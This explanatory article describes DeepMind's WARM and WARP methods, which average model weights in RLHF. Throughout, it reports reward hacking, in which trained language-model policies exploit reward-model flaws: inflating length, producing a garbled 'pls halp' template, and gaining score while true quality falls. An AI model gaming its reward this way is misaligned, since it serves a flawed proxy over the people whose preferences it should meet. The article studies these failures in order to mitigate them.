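# WARM and WARP: Google DeepMind's weight-averaging methods for training language models on human preferences

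## Reward hacking and the idea of averaging model weights

WARM (weight averaged reward models) and WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies) are two Google DeepMind methods for training language models on human preferences. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) described the first in January 2024, and *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) described the second in June. Both methods train several versions of a model separately, average each parameter across the versions, and keep the single model that results. They apply this to different parts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). WARM averages the model that scores responses, to make the scores harder to exploit. WARP averages the language model being trained, to gain reward while staying closer to the starting model.

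### How RLHF works

RLHF starts from a language model that has been pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then collect example responses and train the model to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and it produces the SFT model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this step in building InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3.

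Next, the model generates several responses to the same prompt, and a labeller picks the one they prefer. Ouyang's team had labellers rank four to nine responses at a time, because a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and response.

The training rests on an assumption from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model: the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the preferred response, y⁻ for the rejected one, r for the score and σ for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. The loss on one pair is

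loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Suppose a labeller prefers summary A to summary B, and the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The gap of 0.8 gives A a 69% chance of being preferred, and the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the scores were reversed, A's chance would be 31% and the loss 1.17. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap in favour of the summary the labeller preferred, and at a gap of 2 the loss is 0.13. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore shift the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

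In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, generates responses to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This stage needs no new human labels. It does usually include a brake, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy π and a reference model π₀, the anchor, which is normally the SFT model:

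maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The training code subtracts β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) from the score of each response. If a response is twenty times as probable under the policy as under the anchor, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.3 points. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained.

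### What reward hacking looks like

The reward model only approximates what people want. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score by exploiting errors in that approximation, without better meeting the real objective. Many papers call it over-optimisation.

Length is the best-documented case. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked how often other people and the reward model each ranked the edited version higher. When the edit shortened the summary, people ranked it higher 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. The reward model was biased towards longer summaries, so a policy can raise its reward by writing more.

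Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) later measured how much of the reward gain can come from longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, they ran RLHF on three datasets and grouped the outputs into bins 20 tokens wide to compare responses of similar length. On WebGPT, a set of questions with long answers, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the reward gain remained after they controlled for length. The share was 27% on a dialogue dataset and 53% on technical questions. They also trained a policy with length as the only reward. On WebGPT, it beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were language models used in place of people, and may have had a length bias of their own. Longer answers can also be better, so not all of this growth is hacking, but the learned reward seems to have added little beyond length on WebGPT.

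Reward hacking becomes obvious with further optimisation. When Stiennon's team over-optimised a policy against one of their smaller reward models, the policy summarised quite different Reddit posts using nearly the same garbled template, with misspellings, strings of question marks and a closing "pls halp". By that point, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

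Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the whole curve. Human labels are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human, used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. As a policy trained against a small model, its gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

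gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks where log d equals a/b − 1, and all optimisation after that does harm, while the score that the developer can actually see may go on climbing. In a real project there is no gold model to show where the peak lies.

Ramé and colleagues also want WARP to limit forgetting and loss of diversity, two problems that often accompany reward hacking. Forgetting occurs because fine-tuning covers a narrow range of prompts, and abilities from pre-training can decay outside that range. Ouyang's team found that InstructGPT did worse on reading-comprehension and translation benchmarks after fine-tuning, which they called an "alignment tax", and they recovered much of the loss by mixing pre-training text into the updates. When a policy loses diversity, it gives much the same response every time, which limits creative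 uses and can lead to systematic refusals. Even a perfect reward model would not fix either problem, because forgetting happens on prompts outside the fine-tuning set, and maximising reward alone favours putting all the probability on the top-scoring response. The KL penalty affects all three problems, which is why the WARP paper compares policies on both reward and KL.

### Two causes

The WARM paper traces reward hacking to two weaknesses in reward models. The first is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it later receives. Developers collect the preference pairs before reinforcement learning begins, often using responses from other models. The policy then changes with every update, and its responses grow less like those in the dataset. A reward model that relies on a shortcut such as length may do well on the original pairs but fail on the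 new responses. Ramé and colleagues add that reward models tend to give more extreme scores to unfamiliar text. Extreme scores pull the policy further from the training data, where the scores are even less reliable. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the original dataset gives little warning of this problem, since it can correlate poorly with accuracy after the shift.

The second cause is inconsistent labels. Labellers get tired, misread instructions or fall back on easy cues such as bullet points and politeness, and they also honestly disagree. The WARM paper cites the 72.6% agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers and calls it low. Ouyang and colleagues, who produced the figure, call it "quite high". It is respectable for a subjective task, since the researchers in Stiennon's summarisation project themselves agreed on only 73% of pairs. But it also means that a second labeller would have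 reversed more than a quarter of the training labels. A reward model with enough capacity can memorise inconsistent labels, along with any accidental features that would explain them.

### The remedies available by 2024, and their costs

Ramé lists three standard defences in the slides for *WARM*. The one that needs the fewest resources is a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the policy where the reward model is dependable but also limits real improvement. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty on WebGPT, answers shrank from 230 tokens to 120 and the average reward fell from 0.25 to −0.06, losing a little under half of the gain over the SFT model's −0.45. At even higher settings, training did not converge. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like early stopping, in that it did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance. They warned that this result might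 depend on their training settings.

Developers can also address distribution shift directly by gathering new preferences on the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model, but this requires more human labelling. Stiennon's training set took thousands of labeller hours, and doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

More recent work suggests that simply collecting more preference data helps little. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a limit on the true reward that a policy can gain from M comparisons within a KL budget K. The gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. If data is the limiting factor, going from 100,000 comparisons to 200,000 increases the gain by about 3%. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller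 reward models, fitted the formula closely. But the theory assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, so it limits what more data of the same kind can do and doesn't establish how much well-targeted new data would help.

The third defence, prediction ensembling, is the most similar to WARM. Developers train several reward models, run all of them on each response and average the scores. If one model overrates a strange response and the others do not, averaging reduces the effect of the mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced over-optimisation. Ensembles whose members differed from pre-training onwards worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Some hacking remained in every ensemble because all the members made similar errors, which averaging cannot remove. Ensembles also need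 memory and computation in proportion to the number of members, since every member must score each response that the policy generates in training.

### Averaging weights instead of predictions

Weight averaging would leave only one model to run, but it is not obvious that it should work. Suppose a toy network multiplies its input by w and then by v. With w = 2 and v = 3 it computes six times the input, and so does a second network with w = −2 and v = −3. Averaging their predictions still gives six times the input, but averaging their weights makes both w and v zero, so the merged network always outputs zero. Real networks have many such symmetries. For example, their hidden units can swap places without changing the output, and two networks trained separately will generally have their units in different orders.

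When the two sets of weights lie close together, averaging the weights gives nearly the same result as averaging the predictions. If the second network instead has w = 2.2 and v = 2.8, the averaged weights are 2.1 and 2.9, which multiply the input by 6.09. The averaged predictions are 6.08 times the input. Under that condition, weight averaging approximates an ensemble but takes less computation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists Ramé's 2024 work among the ensemble methods.

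Whether large networks meet the condition is an empirical matter, and the relevant observation goes by the name of linear mode connectivity. The WARM paper states it for two fine-tuned models with weights φ₁ and φ₂. For every mixing proportion λ between 0 and 1,

accuracy( (1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂ ) ≥ (1 − λ) · accuracy(φ₁) + λ · accuracy(φ₂)

If one model is right on 76% of pairs and another on 75%, the model made by averaging their weights equally should be right on at least 75.5%.

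According to *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025), Nagarajan and Kolter first saw the effect in 2019, in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The networks started from the same weights but received their data in different orders. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues coined the name in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). In their larger image models, two runs were connected if they shared the first part of training, according to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022). Neyshabur and colleagues showed in 2020 that models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights are also connected.

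This is why both WARM and WARP need shared pre-training. Pre-training largely determines what each unit does, and fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way from there, so the fine-tuned models tend to stay in one region of low error. Models trained from scratch usually end up in different regions, even when they start from the same random weights. Shared pre-training doesn't guarantee a single region, though. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues found that text classifiers fine-tuned from one pre-trained model could settle in a few separate regions, and that models in different regions generalised differently. Anyone who wants to average a new kind of model therefore has to check that the fine-tuned models share a region.

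Ramé had been working on such averages for some time. His work built on model soups, a 2022 method from Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues that fine-tunes one model many times with different settings and averages the resulting weights. This improves accuracy without adding computation when the model runs. Ramé's DiWA (diverse weight averaging), from the same year, applied the technique to distribution shift and stressed that the models must differ, since averaging identical models gains nothing. But connectivity requires the models to stay close, which limits how much they can differ. Model ratatouille (2023) sought more variety by fine-tuning copies on different auxiliary tasks before the final fine-tuning, so that they shared only their pre-training.

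Rewarded soups, also from 2023, applied the idea to RLHF. Ramé and colleagues trained separate policies on different rewards and interpolated between their weights, which let users choose the balance between objectives after training. According to the WARM paper, earlier work on RLHF had averaged only policies, not the reward models used to train them.

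## WARM: one reward model averaged from several

To apply weight averaging to reward models, Ramé and colleagues needed models that differed but still shared a region of low error.

### The procedure

The scoring layer of each reward model is a linear map from the network's internal features to a score. If that layer started from random values, early updates would distort the features differently in each run. Ramé's team therefore first trains the scoring layer alone, with the rest of the network frozen, a step called linear probing. All the runs then start from the same probed layer.

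Ramé and colleagues then fine-tune M copies on the same preference pairs, using a different order for each copy. Each run also uses one of three learning rates (0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001) and a dropout rate of 5% or 10%, which is the share of units that training switches off at random. They keep the range of settings narrow to preserve linear mode connectivity.

WARM also varies the starting point, using a technique called Baklava. Different reward models start from different checkpoints of a single SFT run, saved at steps 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000. This adds variety without extra training, because the SFT run passes through those checkpoints anyway. A very early checkpoint, however, yields a much less accurate reward model. The name refers to the diamond shape of the diagram, in which paths fan out from one pre-trained model and meet again in the average.

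The last step is a plain average of the weights φ:

φ(WARM) = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

In the main experiments, the team trained ten reward models and ranked them by accuracy on 92,000 pairs of summaries written by different models from those that generated the training data. "M = 6" means the average of the six best. They also tried averaging checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run, which would take less compute, but accuracy improved less because early checkpoints were too inaccurate and late ones were too similar to each other.

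The extra cost of WARM lies in the M fine-tunings, which can run in parallel on separate machines.

### Why averaging might reduce reward hacking

The argument for WARM relies on the similarity between averaging models' weights and averaging their predictions, known as ensembling. An ensemble cancels errors that vary between training runs, and Ramé and colleagues argue that these are the main errors on unfamiliar text. If a weight average behaves like an ensemble, it should stay reliable for longer as the policy's outputs drift away from the training data.

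The researchers checked this by mixing pairs of reward models in different proportions. On the unfamiliar summaries, the weight average and the ensemble had almost the same accuracy, and both beat the individual models. The gains were small, with every accuracy in the comparison between 75.8% and 76.5%.

This doesn't explain why weight averaging can do better than an ensemble. The team explains that with a simplified two-layer network. The first layer picks out features of the input, and the second turns them into a score. Let f = 1 if a run learns a given feature and f = 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability that it does. A learned feature must pass through both layers, so its contribution to one run's score is proportional to f × f.

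An ensemble multiplies first and averages afterwards. Since f × f equals f, the average over many runs is p. Weight averaging averages each layer first and then multiplies, which gives p × p:

ensemble: average of (f × f) → p

weight average: (average of f) × (average of f) → p²

Suppose 90% of runs learn whether a summary covers the main point of a post, and 20% learn an accidental quirk of the dataset. The ensemble gives these features weights of 0.9 and 0.2, while the weight average gives them 0.81 and 0.04. The useful feature counts about twenty times as much as the quirk in the weight average, compared with four and a half times in the ensemble. Ramé and colleagues argue that runs memorise wrong labels through such rarely learned features, so weight averaging should reduce memorisation. They also expect the reward to change less sharply when a response changes slightly, which should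 make reinforcement learning more stable.

If every run also learns a length bias, that bias has a p of 1. Because 1² is also 1, weight averaging does not reduce it. Its relative weight rises slightly, from 1.11 to 1.23 times that of the useful feature.

The derivation rests on strong assumptions. Features do not overlap, the input contains little noise, and a run learns each feature completely or not at all. The second layer is the best possible fit given unlimited data, and the number of runs tends to infinity. With a finite number of runs M, the same algebra gives an expected weight of p² + p(1 − p)/M, so the quirk would keep a weight of 0.12 with two models and about 0.07 with six. For a network with L layers, Ramé and colleagues extend the result to a weight of p^L. Taken literally, this formula means that ten layers would cut the useful feature's weight to 0.35 and leave the length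 bias at 1. It is a better guide to which features lose weight than to how much they lose. It also describes how weight averaging differs from ensembling, and that difference should be small when the models' weights are close together.

To test the prediction about memorisation, the team swapped 25% of the training labels and trained new reward models. On the swapped pairs, weight averages agreed with the wrong labels less often than ensembles did. They were slightly worse than ensembles on correctly labelled training pairs and slightly better on unfamiliar summaries, as the theory predicts. But much of the memorisation remained. For the pair of models in the main comparison, the weight average still agreed with at least 45% of the swapped labels. A model that had memorised none of them would agree only when it misjudged a pair, which would be about 23% of the time, based on accuracy on held-out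 data.

Random swaps are also the kind of noise WARM handles best, because they have no pattern and different runs tend to memorise them differently. But if labellers habitually favour long answers or bullet points, every run can learn that pattern.

### The experiments

All the experiments used Reddit TL;DR, the dataset of posts and summaries from Stiennon's project. The reward models were PaLM-XXS, a small Google language model. A much larger model, PaLM-L, supplied the preference labels. It wrote out its reasoning before each choice and compared each pair of summaries in both orders, to offset any bias towards the first or second position.

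Ramé and colleagues judged the results in two ways. First, a control reward model scored each summary. This model was larger than the reward models under test, was pre-trained separately, and reached 80.1% accuracy on the unfamiliar pairs. Second, PaLM-L compared summaries directly, which yielded win rates.

The first experiments used best-of-N selection, in which the SFT model writes N summaries and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The SFT model's weights don't change. Summaries selected by WARM beat a randomly chosen SFT summary up to 92.5% of the time. Most of this advantage comes from selection itself, since single reward models also beat random choice easily. Against summaries chosen by WARM with M = 6, those chosen by single models and by a two-model ensemble won less than half the time, but at least 38% of the time with clean labels.

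Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the policy can move much further from the SFT model. Choosing the best of 1,000 summaries gives a KL of at most about 5.9, while the reinforcement-learning runs reached several hundred. After 3,500 steps, the policy trained with WARM at M = 6 beat the SFT model in 99.8% of comparisons and beat a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model in 79.4%. At equal step counts, the margin varied with the number of steps and the strength of the KL penalty.

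WARM delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. With every reward model, the control reward rose, peaked and then collapsed, so developers must still stop training in time. Averaging more models raised the peak and delayed the collapse, except that going from M = 6 to M = 10 only delayed the collapse. The four added models were the least accurate of the ten, which Ramé and colleagues suspect is why the peak did not rise. Because of the delay, a policy trained with WARM does best under a weaker KL penalty, which gives it more room to improve.

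### How strong the evidence is

The experiments cover one task, with short outputs and small models. No person rated any of the summaries. Ramé and colleagues say that human preferences would have been ideal and that they used PaLM-L because it was cheaper. They cite earlier work in which labels from language models matched human judgements about as well as people match each other.

PaLM-L both labelled the training data and judged the policies. This makes sense for measuring reward hacking, because PaLM-L's preferences are the real objective in this setup, much as the gold model's were in Gao's experiments. A policy that loses by those preferences has exploited the reward model. But if PaLM-L favours longer summaries, the reward models will learn to favour them too, and PaLM-L will then prefer the policies that write them. The team reported rewards, win rates and KL but not summary length,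 so it is unclear how much of the 79.4% win rate reflects longer text.

The comparison with ensembles is also limited, because the team ran ensembles only at M = 2 due to the computation they require. At that size, WARM did clearly better in reinforcement learning, which is surprising given how similar the two methods were in accuracy. The results therefore support WARM for a developer who can run only one or two reward models, but they don't show whether an ensemble of six models would match WARM with six.

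Ramé's team also used the same 92,000 pairs to choose which models to average and to report accuracy. With so many pairs and only ten candidates, chance can have inflated the accuracy only slightly, and the best single model had the same advantage. Some of these pairs came from policies that had already been through RLHF, so the ranking drew on text somewhat like what the new policies would write. In practice, a developer would need a similar labelled set to rank models this way. Even with such data, the second-ranked reward model did better than the first in one best-of-N test.

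The WARM paper acknowledges two advantages of ensembles. Disagreement among the members can be a sign that a score is unreliable, although Eisenstein and colleagues found that simply averaging the members' scores often works about as well as methods that use disagreement. Ensembles can also combine models with different architectures or different pre-training, which weight averaging cannot do.

### Errors that every reward model shares

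Experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues indicate how much that restriction may matter. They pre-trained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which produced 25 reward models for each task and model size. On familiar data, the accuracies of the 25 models typically varied by less than one percentage point.

The differences appeared when they used one reward model to select responses and scored its choices with the others. Models from the same pre-training run overrated those choices, while models from other pre-training runs gave them much lower scores. Two reward models with different pre-training picked different best responses out of 16 more than half the time. Reward models that share their pre-training evidently share many errors, and WARM can average only such models.

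Different pre-training did not remove every shared error either. Policies trained against ensembles wrote summaries that were too short when the reward was factual accuracy and too long when it was general quality. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Ramé and colleagues accept that WARM has the same limitation, and say that if every reward model relies on length, the average probably will too.

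Newer reward models still have such weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the scoring. The models preferred the good answer in 67.53% to 84.07% of pairs on average, but some did far worse on particular tricks. One model preferred it in only 21.43% of the "hedge stripping" pairs. Larger models were not reliably better.

### Later tests and rival methods

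Several later papers used WARM as a baseline. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They used general instructions instead of summaries, and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. With ordinary PPO, the policy won only 0.10% of length-adjusted comparisons with the SFT model, and its answers were more than twice as long as the SFT model's. With WARM, the policy won 60.67%, and its answers were 19% longer than the SFT model's.

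This is good evidence that WARM's benefit extends beyond summarisation and Google's own experiments. But two simpler methods did better. Rescaling the reward by its running minimum and maximum gave 66.98%, and the team's own method, Preference as Reward, gave 70.81%. Preference as Reward replaces the raw score r with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference response. This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new response. A response five points above the reference gets 0.993 and one ten points above gets 0.99995, so the policy gains almost nothing from extreme scores. The method needs only one reward model, and developers could combine it with WARM.

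In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with WARM and with several other defences against reward hacking. Their own method, EPPO, penalises a change in the policy's final layer that they found accompanies reward hacking. GPT-4 compared EPPO's responses with those of each alternative. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that EPPO won, so a lower figure means the alternative did better against EPPO.

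| Opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm instructions | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 76 | 78 | 68 | 66 |
| Ensemble, average score | 64 | 66 | 57 | 52 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 59 | 46 | 51 | 57 |
| WARM | 56 | 57 | 53 | 43 |

WARM performed better than the ensemble on all four datasets, which supports the original comparison, but it was not consistently better than a KL penalty. These comparisons are indirect because each method was compared with the same opponent, and in both papers the researchers were testing WARM against a method of their own.

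WARM did worse when the bias was tied to quality. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that WARM did not stop RLHF from amplifying a bias that appeared mainly in the better responses. It also found that two rival methods limited the bias but improved quality less.

Other researchers try to remove a known bias directly. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two scoring layers, one for length and one for quality, and uses only the quality score in reinforcement learning. This improved the trade-off between score and length in the paper's own experiments. In the test by Fu and colleagues, however, the model trained with ODIN won no length-adjusted comparisons and produced answers four times as long as the SFT model's.

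Suppressing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. One likely reason is that a length penalty discourages careful qualifications, and reward models tend to favour confident answers. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

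A more general approach is to reward relevance to the prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, trained a decoder to reconstruct a prompt from the response. A poor reconstruction suggests that the response reflects style more than the question. Training reward models with this signal raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 83.22% to 86.83%.

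Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address distribution shift instead. They periodically pause reinforcement learning to retrain the reward model on the original pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. If both responses in a pair have become twice as probable, the pair counts four times as much. The method needs no new labels and outperformed standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot tasks. WARM, by contrast, keeps the same reward model throughout training.

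## WARP: averaging the policies themselves

A better reward model delays reward hacking, but the developer still has to decide how far the policy may move from the SFT model. A KL penalty that is too strong holds the reward down. When Ramé and colleagues used the SFT model as the anchor, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 with the penalty strength β set to 0.1, and at about −0.46 with β set to 0.01. With no penalty, the reward rose quickly, but the KL reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, and the team stopped training there. They attribute most of the rise in reward to hacking.

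A policy's reward therefore has to be judged together with its KL. The team compares policies by their KL–reward Pareto front, the set of policies for which no alternative has both higher reward and lower KL. Suppose one policy has a reward of 0.5 at a KL of 50 and another has 0.6 at a KL of 100. Both belong to the front, because each is better on one measure. A new policy with a reward of 0.7 at a KL of 40 would displace them both. WARP averages weights at three points in training to try to improve the whole front. The KL in these comparisons is always measured from the SFT model, even when training uses a different anchor.

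### A moving anchor

During each reinforcement-learning run, WARP uses an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's own weights as the anchor. After every training step, the anchor moves a small fraction μ of the way towards the policy:

θ(anchor) ← (1 − μ) · θ(anchor) + μ · θ(policy)

With μ at 0.01, the anchor would need 69 steps to close half the gap to a policy that had stopped changing. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy moves more than how far it can go. Early in the run, the anchor is still close to the SFT model, so the penalty keeps the policy close to that model too. As the anchor moves toward the policy, the policy can move further from the SFT model.

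Ramé and colleagues see the quality of the anchor as a further benefit. Averaging the weights from many steps often gives a better model than the latest weights alone, so the penalty pulls the policy towards a good model. When they tested this on policies trained with the ordinary SFT anchor, each policy's moving average matched or beat the policy itself on the KL–reward comparison. The drawback is that the training objective no longer ties the policy directly to the SFT model, so WARP has to restore that tie later.

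The experimental setup in the WARP paper gives μ as 0.01, and the appendix confirms that value for all the main runs with a moving anchor. One passage gives 0.1, which would make the anchor follow about ten times faster, but this appears to be a slip. Halving μ or doubling β improved the front slightly but slowed training.

### Merging separately trained policies

WARP trains M policies from the same starting weights, each with its own moving anchor. The runs differ only in the order of the prompts. Each run produces a task vector δ, the difference between the policy's final weights and its starting weights. WARP merges these task vectors by spherical linear interpolation, a technique from computer animation. For two policies,

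θ(merged) = θ(start) + [ sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω ] · δ₁ + [ sin(λΩ) / sin Ω ] · δ₂

where Ω is the angle between the task vectors and λ sets the share of the second policy. The calculation runs separately for each of the model's 28 layers.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the task vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular and have length 1. At the midpoint, λ = 0.5, spherical interpolation multiplies each vector by sin 45° / sin 90°, or 0.707. The merged task vector is (0.707, 0.707), which also has length 1. Linear interpolation multiplies each by 0.5 and gives (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.707. Both merged vectors point in the same direction, but the spherical one is 41% longer.

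This example is close to what Ramé and colleagues found in practice. The task vectors of their policies had nearly equal lengths and were almost perpendicular, whereas earlier work on supervised fine-tuning found angles of 40° to 80°. The researchers suspect that the angles are wider because each policy learns from its own responses instead of imitating the same examples. The spherical merge earned a higher reward than either policy at a slightly higher KL. The linear merge lowered the KL and gained less reward, as expected from its shorter step. Extending the linear merge beyond its normal endpoint closed part of the gap, but the spherical merge still did better at high rewards.

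To merge more than two policies, the team adds them one at a time. With three perpendicular task vectors, this gives coefficients of 0.61, 0.61 and 0.50, so the last policy counts for less. They describe the procedure as "certainly" suboptimal, but the results varied little across five repetitions.

### Interpolating back and starting again

WARP then keeps only part of the merged step, by interpolating linearly back towards the starting weights:

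θ(new) = (1 − η) · θ(start) + η · θ(merged)

The usual value of η is 0.3. In the two-weight example, this shrinks the step from (0.707, 0.707) to about (0.21, 0.21), which has a length of 0.3.

Giving up 70% of the step makes sense if it reduces the KL by a larger proportion than the reward gain. Ramé and colleagues show that this should happen under two assumptions. If interpolating the weights has nearly the same effect as interpolating the models' predictions, the new policy has at most 30% of the merged policy's KL. If the reward rises more slowly as η increases, the new policy keeps at least 30% of the reward gain. The second assumption is based on their measurements, not on theory. In those measurements, the KL rose almost in proportion to η, so most of the benefit seems to come from the reward rising faster early in the step than later.

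The new weights become the starting point for another round, with new policies and new anchors. A value of 0.3 leaves room for later rounds to move further. With 0.5 instead, the second round did better at high KL but worse below a KL of about 65. After the final round, the developer can choose any balance of reward and KL without more training by interpolating between the SFT model and the last merged policy.

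### Results on Gemma 7B

Ramé and colleagues tested WARP in 2024 on Gemma 7B. They trained the model on conversation prompts using REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than PPO. A single run normally lasted 9,000 steps.

The moving anchor gave a better KL-reward front than the fixed SFT anchor at every penalty strength tested. With the weaker penalty, β = 0.01, the fixed anchor matched the moving one at low KL but could not reach the same rewards. Merging two policies and interpolating back improved on both policies' training runs, and merging up to five improved the front further. Interpolating back from a single policy helped much less. Averaging four checkpoints from one run before interpolating added nothing, which suggests that policies must come from separate runs to differ enough for merging to help.

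The team then ran five rounds with two policies each. The front improved every time, but by less in later rounds. They also compared responses with those of three Mistral AI models, scoring each comparison 0.5 for "slightly better", 1 for "better" and 1.5 for "much better", with negative scores for losses and zero for ties.

| Model | Against Mixtral 8x7B | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mistral 7B v1 |
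|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.0 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| One policy with a moving anchor | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The policy trained with only a moving anchor did about as well as Gemma 1.1, the version Google had already released. The further improvement came from merging and repeated rounds. The margins are modest. If the preferred answer had been only "slightly better" in every win and loss, a score of 0.18 would mean that wins exceeded losses by 36 percentage points. The gains stopped after the third round, and the differences among the last four rounds are small enough to be noise.

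The third-round policy also outscored Gemma 1.1 on all six benchmarks. It scored 66.8 against Gemma 1.1's 55.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 31.0 against 25.6 on the harder MATH set. On MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, it scored only slightly higher, at 57.6 against 56.4. Its coding scores were three to six points higher. These results show that WARP produced a better model than the existing release. They are weaker evidence that averaging prevents forgetting, because the comparison doesn't include the SFT model from which WARP started or a single policy trained by the same team.

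### Did WARP reduce reward hacking?

Ramé and colleagues announced WARP as a way to optimise the reward "while mitigating forgetting/hacking". The evidence that it mitigates hacking is indirect. In the WARM experiments, a larger control reward model showed when a policy's apparent gains were false. For WARP, the team trained with their largest reward model, so they had no stronger one to check the results. They relied on KL instead, reasoning that the reward model is accurate near the SFT model and easier to exploit further away.

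That reasoning is sound for a single training run, where Gao's experiments showed the true score falling once the KL grew too large. But two policies at the same KL may not have exploited the reward model equally, because KL measures how much the responses have changed, not whether they have improved. A method that earns more reward at a given KL may have found better responses or a more efficient way to exploit the reward model.

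Ramé and colleagues found a sign of the second possibility in their results. Responses grew longer as the KL increased, and third-round policies wrote longer responses than first-round policies *at the same KL*. Some of WARP's improvement on the front may therefore come from the length bias discussed earlier. The rewards also kept improving in the fourth and fifth rounds, when the results of comparisons with Mistral's models had stopped improving. Mild reward hacking would produce that pattern, but so might a limit on what the model could learn.

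The team reduced the length bias by subtracting 0.0005 from the reward for each token, or 0.1 for every 200 tokens. Responses became much shorter. Merging a policy trained with this penalty and one trained without it also limited the length, and gave a better front than merging two ordinary policies. The differences between the policies helped here, as they had in the earlier work on weight averaging. But the developer had to know about the bias to add the penalty.

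KL is better supported as a measure of lost diversity. The team found that a policy's responses to the same prompt became more alike as its KL rose, so a policy that reaches a given reward at lower KL should give more varied responses.

### The cost of training

The first round trained two policies for 9,000 steps each, and the second and third trained two for 7,000 each. The three rounds took 46,000 steps in total, about five times as many as a single run. The two policies in each round can train in parallel, but the rounds must run one after another, so the process takes at least as long as 23,000 consecutive steps. Running the finished model takes no more compute than usual.

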